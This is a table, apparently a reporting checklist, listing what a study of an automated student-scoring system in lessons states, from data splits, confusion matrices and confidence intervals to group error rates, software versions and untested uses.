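| Split | What the researchers kept out of training, and how many students were in the test |
| Counts | The full confusion matrix, including "cannot tell"; for numerical scores, their mean and spread |
| Simple comparison | The result of always giving the most common answer or the average score |
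| Statistics | The exact version of each coefficient, with recall and precision for each category |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval that allows for repeated ratings of the same students |
| Missing data | The share of time without a score, for each student, and results that count those gaps |
| Groups | False alarms and missed cases in each group, with the number of students |
| Other evidence | Links with learning, self-reports or planned changes in the lesson, including results that failed |
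| Version | Software, cameras, cut-offs and prompts used in the test, and any changes since |
| Limits | Uses, ages, subjects and types of lesson that the study did not test |
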